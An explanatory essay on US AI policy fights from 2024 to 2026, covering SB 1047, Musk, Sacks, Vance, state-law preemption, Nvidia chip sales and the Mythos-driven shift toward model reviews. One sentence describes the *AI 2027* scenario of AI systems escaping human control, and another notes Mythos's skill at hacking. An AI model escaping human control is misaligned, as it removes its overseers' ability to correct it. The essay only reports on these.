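A Californian bill, SB 1047, divided the tech right in the summer of 2024. It would have required safety assessments and outside audits for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made their developers liable for some harms. Andreessen's firm campaigned against it. Musk backed it six weeks after endorsing Trump. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote on X, adding that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Elon Musk advocates for California AI safety bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

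Nathan Calvin, a campaigner who helped shape the bill, thought its opponents cared less about its details than about stopping regulation before it could grow. "They want this to stop here," he said in 80,000 Hours' *Nathan Calvin on California’s AI bill SB 1047*.

That is not quite fair to Andreessen Horowitz. According to The Daily Upside, the firm has since told Congress that states should be able to enforce laws against harmful uses of AI in areas such as consumer protection and children's safety. So it accepts some rules on how people use AI, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated how companies develop it. A law on uses can punish a fraudster after the fraud, but safety advocates want tests before release because they fear harms too large to repair afterwards.

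Direct financial interest doesn't easily explain Musk's support for the bill, since xAI was building models large enough to fall under it. Rivalry is a more plausible motive, because the bill would also have bound OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded in 2015, left and was by then suing. He had invited the same suspicion the year before. Fortune (2023) pointed out that he signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development in March 2023 and launched xAI before the six months were up.

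Musk's motives became an issue in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified in April 2026 that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI while he expected to control it (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream* reports that he lost the case, but losing does not prove that he feigned his fear. He says he worried about AI long before he had a competing company. Rivalry probably affects which companies he accuses more than it affects whether he thinks AI is dangerous.

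### The safety advocates' reply

In 2025 Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, brought the bootlegger argument into the White House. That October he accused Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's advantage. In November he blamed public hostility to AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex", a claim covered by Roytburg (2025) in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

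Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long rebuttal of what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. Reid Hoffman, who like Sacks is a member of the PayPal Mafia, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman's venture firm had invested in the company, so there may be a financial motive on this side of the argument too.

The best answer to the charge that AI regulation serves incumbents is that they would bear most of its cost. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, concentrates on AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to TechCrunch (2025). Buchanan told Klein that the leading labs had not asked for the requirement to share test results and that some were unhappy about it. Altman has said he wants regulation only for "new and untested" work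 at the frontier, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Anthropic supported SB 53 and can afford to comply, but because the law spares small companies, it does little to protect large ones from their competition.

Sacks makes a stronger point when he asks who funds the warnings. Donor influence is a fair subject for scrutiny, though it doesn't affect whether the risks are real. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* raised the concern that placing outside experts in government gives wealthy donors more say over policy. Buchanan, whose own post was in question, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

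Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that in 2026 the Trump White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to its Mythos model from roughly 50 companies to 120, partly because the model was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. This is some evidence for the doomers' warnings about misuse, the more modest part of their case, but it does not show that Yudkowsky is right to expect human extinction.

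## Vance and the administration's AI policy, 2025 to 2026

Vance was making a version of Andreessen's bootlegger argument in the Senate before Sacks brought it into the White House. At a Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024, days before he joined Trump's ticket, Vance said that the chief executives who told Congress about the terrible dangers of AI often ran companies that were already ahead. He worried that rules written under pressure from them would help them more than consumers.

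Vance distrusted large companies more than the start-up investors did. He had called for the break-up of Google and praised Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Venture capitalists resented her scrutiny of mergers. He also counted left-wing bias in chatbots among the biggest risks of AI, and proposed open-source models as the remedy. He and the investors both wanted few rules and many competitors in AI, but they disagreed about the large companies that buy start-ups.

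### The Paris speech

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that, according to Platformer, effectively ended the safety-testing requirements. On February 11, 2025, Vance presented the new administration's position at an international AI summit in Paris.

Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and he warned that too much regulation might kill the industry just as it was taking off. He repeated his point from the Senate that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should check who would benefit. He was questioning incumbents' motives and the timing of regulation, which he could do without thinking the risks were imaginary.

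He was harsher about foreign regulation, complaining about the European Union's rules on online content and data privacy and saying America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Google and Meta were among the companies with the most to gain from his defence, though Vance attacked the power of such incumbents at home.

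Vance promised workers that AI would make them more productive and would never replace human beings. He gave a fuller argument in March at an Andreessen Horowitz conference in Washington, where he called himself a member of both the techno-optimist and the populist tribes. He argued that cheap labour, whether from factories abroad or from immigration, is a crutch that lets companies put off investing in better technology. If the government restricts both, he said, companies have to innovate, and American workers share the gains. This argument gives investors and populists a reason to support the same trade and immigration policy. It offers little to a worker whose job AI can do, because an employer who replaces staff with software is also investing in better technology.

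Vance sounded less dismissive of safety in May 2025, when he told Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control within a few years. Asked whether the government could pause development if it had to, he said he didn't know, because China might continue. In 2026, he again questioned whether a pause would work.

### The moratorium and Musk's break with Trump

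With Biden's order gone and no federal law expected, the states became the main source of AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause was an attempt at preemption, the use of federal power to override state laws. Supporters argued that start-ups could not comply with fifty different sets of rules, while critics replied that Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state laws.

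Some of the strongest opposition came from the right. Bannon, once Thiel's link to Trump, campaigned against the clause on his podcast, calling it a gift to the technology companies. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it and would have voted no if she had known. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that restricts AI imitations of musicians, and withdrew from a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Vance broke a tie to pass the rest of the bill later that day, so his vote doesn't show what he thought of the moratorium.

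Musk had also wanted to stop the bill, for reasons unrelated to AI. He had just left the White House, where he led a cost-cutting effort called the Department of Government Efficiency, and he thought the bill would add ruinously to the national debt. "KILL the BILL," he wrote. Trump said Musk was actually angry about losing support for electric cars, and suggested that the government could save money by ending the contracts and subsidies of Musk's companies. Tesla's shares fell about 14% that day.

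Chafkin and Vanek-Smith discussed the quarrel that week on *Everybody's Business*. Bloomberg Businessweek's notes for the June 5 episode describe the relationship as "rather predictably ending in tears" and refer to the economic impact Musk was "supposedly so worried about". The wording may not be Chafkin's, but the scepticism fits his habit of looking first for a financial motive. Musk's motive here is uncertain, because he stood to lose money from the end of the car subsidies but risked far more by attacking a president who controlled his rocket contracts.

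### Sacks and the December order

After the Senate vote, the White House took up the campaign against state laws, with Sacks as its most prominent advocate there. He worked part-time for the government while staying at his venture firm. In July 2025 he, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed an AI Action Plan that discouraged federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. The plan also assigned a small office in the Commerce Department to evaluate the most advanced models for national-security risks, which is some evidence that the administration never completely scorned safety.

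Republican leaders tried and failed that autumn to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. The government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists the order as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI", though the link under that title still contains the blunter phrase "eliminating state law obstruction".

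Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. It also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override those laws but leave child-safety laws alone, a concession to the conservatives who had helped defeat the moratorium.

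In spring 2026, administration officials also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, according to an Axios report cited by Platformer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft in Congress by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would block state laws for three years rather than the ten proposed earlier. A safety group still objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

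### Selling chips to China

Three days before the December order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models, to approved customers in China. The government would take 25% of the proceeds. Sacks had argued for looser export controls, saying that Chinese developers who depend on American chips will not build up a Chinese rival. Opponents, including many who wanted to beat China in AI, replied that China's main shortage was computing power and that Trump was helping to relieve it.

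On December 12, Chafkin and Vanek-Smith discussed the decision with Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge in an episode called "Trump's AI Hail Mary". The episode's notes focus on the economic question of whether the sales would feed AI's growth or make the bubble "all the more explosive when it pops". A Hail Mary is a long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game, so the title implies that the boom needed rescuing. The notes do not record which answer Chafkin favoured.

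An episode from August, "Will AI Crash the Economy?", explains why chip sales might matter to a bubble. Technology companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, much of it with Nvidia, and the rise in Nvidia's value had left ordinary index funds heavily exposed to one industry. A new market in China would support Nvidia's revenue even if American customers cut back. But if AI products failed to earn enough, the extra sales would only delay the bubble's collapse. The episode treats the decision as industrial policy and doesn't address what China would do with the chips, the question that divided Sacks from his critics.

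The 25% share complicates both arguments. Export controls are meant to keep dangerous technology from a rival no matter how much it offers to pay, but earning money on each sale gives the government a reason to approve more of them.

### Anthropic, Mythos and the change of 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful use" of the company's models, while Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to change the terms, the administration moved to label it a "supply chain risk", a designation normally reserved for suppliers that might expose the military to a foreign adversary. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

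The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model then alarmed the administration. Platformer reported in May 2026 that some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while others were trying to get Mythos to more agencies. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

Mythos also changed the administration's view of testing. The New York Times, as quoted by Platformer, reported that officials were discussing a working group on oversight and a formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to give the government early access to their new models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office named in the 2025 plan, took on the reviews. Under Biden, the office was called the US AI Safety Institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed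 it in June 2025, he said its standards would no longer limit innovators.

Platformer attributes the change to Mythos, and the timing supports that. An official who finds predictions of human extinction far-fetched can still take seriously a program that breaks into a power company. But the administration also had political reasons to act. Platformer noted that anger over data centres was putting the administration at odds with its own voters. Bannon, who had opposed the moratorium, went further in October 2025 and joined several leading AI scientists in signing a public statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Populists like Bannon object to a few billionaires deciding the future of work and perhaps of humanity, which applies to Trump's donors as much as to Anthropic.

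Sacks had by then left his job as AI czar for a seat on the president's council of science advisers, where he kept arguing against regulation. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security". Six days later, Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that Sacks had warned that the US led China by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation.

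### Trump, Sacks and Vance in September 2026

In mid-September all three men responded to new warnings about AI, including calls for a pause. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* reported Trump's view that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy". Sacks was milder, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, which still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

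Vance conceded the most, saying in IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) that the administration was concerned about AI development and wanted to "regulate smartly", and that Congress and the White House should agree on the rules. He did not endorse a pause, and again cited competition with China. He also felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging the government to regulate them, which he compared to a Trojan horse. He did not name any company or say what the requests might conceal.

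In the autumn of 2026, Vance was therefore still suspicious of companies that ask for rules, as he had been in the Senate and in Paris. But he had become willing to discuss regulation as something the administration might want. This was a smaller change than the one Platformer saw in the government as a whole, and it left him between Trump, who was denying the problem, and the senators who were drafting a law about it.

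Those senators were considering a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. It would give the industry the preemption it had sought since 2025, in exchange for federal powers that Sacks had resisted over the same period.

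Trump chose a voluntary agreement, releasing a one-page accord on September 29 that he called "morally binding". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should verify them independently, and a committee of the company's board should receive the reports. The accord includes much of what safety advocates had asked for, but not a penalty for companies that ignore it.

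*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the accord's signatories as Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The renaming order, signed the same day, left the legal definition of AI unchanged for now. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This was an odd thing for a politician who distrusts incumbents to celebrate, because every signatory ran or represented one. He could fairly answer that a voluntary accord puts no burden on their smaller rivals, but the accord also lets the largest companies choose their own auditors.

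The midterm elections in November made legislation more likely. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, write that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight, but that state laws will probably continue to differ. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. As of December 2026, the federal government had reviews, executive orders and an accord, but still no general law on AI safety.

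### Testing the 2024 forecast

In July 2024 Chafkin said the donors wanted to be left alone, and Trump's first term suggested to him that they would be.

Chafkin's forecast about AI rules held for more than a year, until Mythos. Trump removed Biden's requirements, and his officials fought the states on the industry's behalf. By late June 2026, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry "reeling" from a proposed system for vetting models, and said some in it yearned for Biden-style regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Politico report that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda thought his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. They had a point about predictability, because a company can't plan around case-by-case decisions the way it can around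 a published rule. But the September accord was voluntary, so Chafkin was more right than wrong about AI rules.

Trump had promised tariffs in the campaign, and in April 2025 he imposed them on nearly every trading partner. Within days he exempted smartphones, computers and chips, much as he had spared Apple in his first term. Small importers got no comparable relief. Large companies can stockpile goods, shift costs or even fly to Mar-a-Lago to negotiate in person, according to the notes to a May 2025 episode of *Everybody's Business*. Trump had shown no sign of abandoning the global tariffs when the Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026. He also carried out his immigration crackdown. Anyone who had followed Thiel's advice not to take Trump literally was badly prepared for both policies.

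The forecast was least accurate about pressure on individual companies. Trump demanded a share of Nvidia's sales in China, took a 10% government stake in the chipmaker Intel, threatened Musk's contracts and tried to shut Anthropic out of government work. Nothing in his first term had prepared investors for the government taking a share of a company's export sales. As early as August 2025, the notes to Chafkin's podcast called Trump's approach to the economy "very hands on" and reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw the Nvidia arrangement as a possible model for other industries.

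Most of those targets had not endorsed Trump in July 2024. The crypto investors who had endorsed him did very well. Regulators dropped their case against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, and in May 2025 Vance told a Bitcoin conference in Las Vegas that the industry had a friend in the White House. Musk, the largest donor, was the exception. Trump threatened to cancel his contracts but never did, and fifteen months later both men signed the accord.
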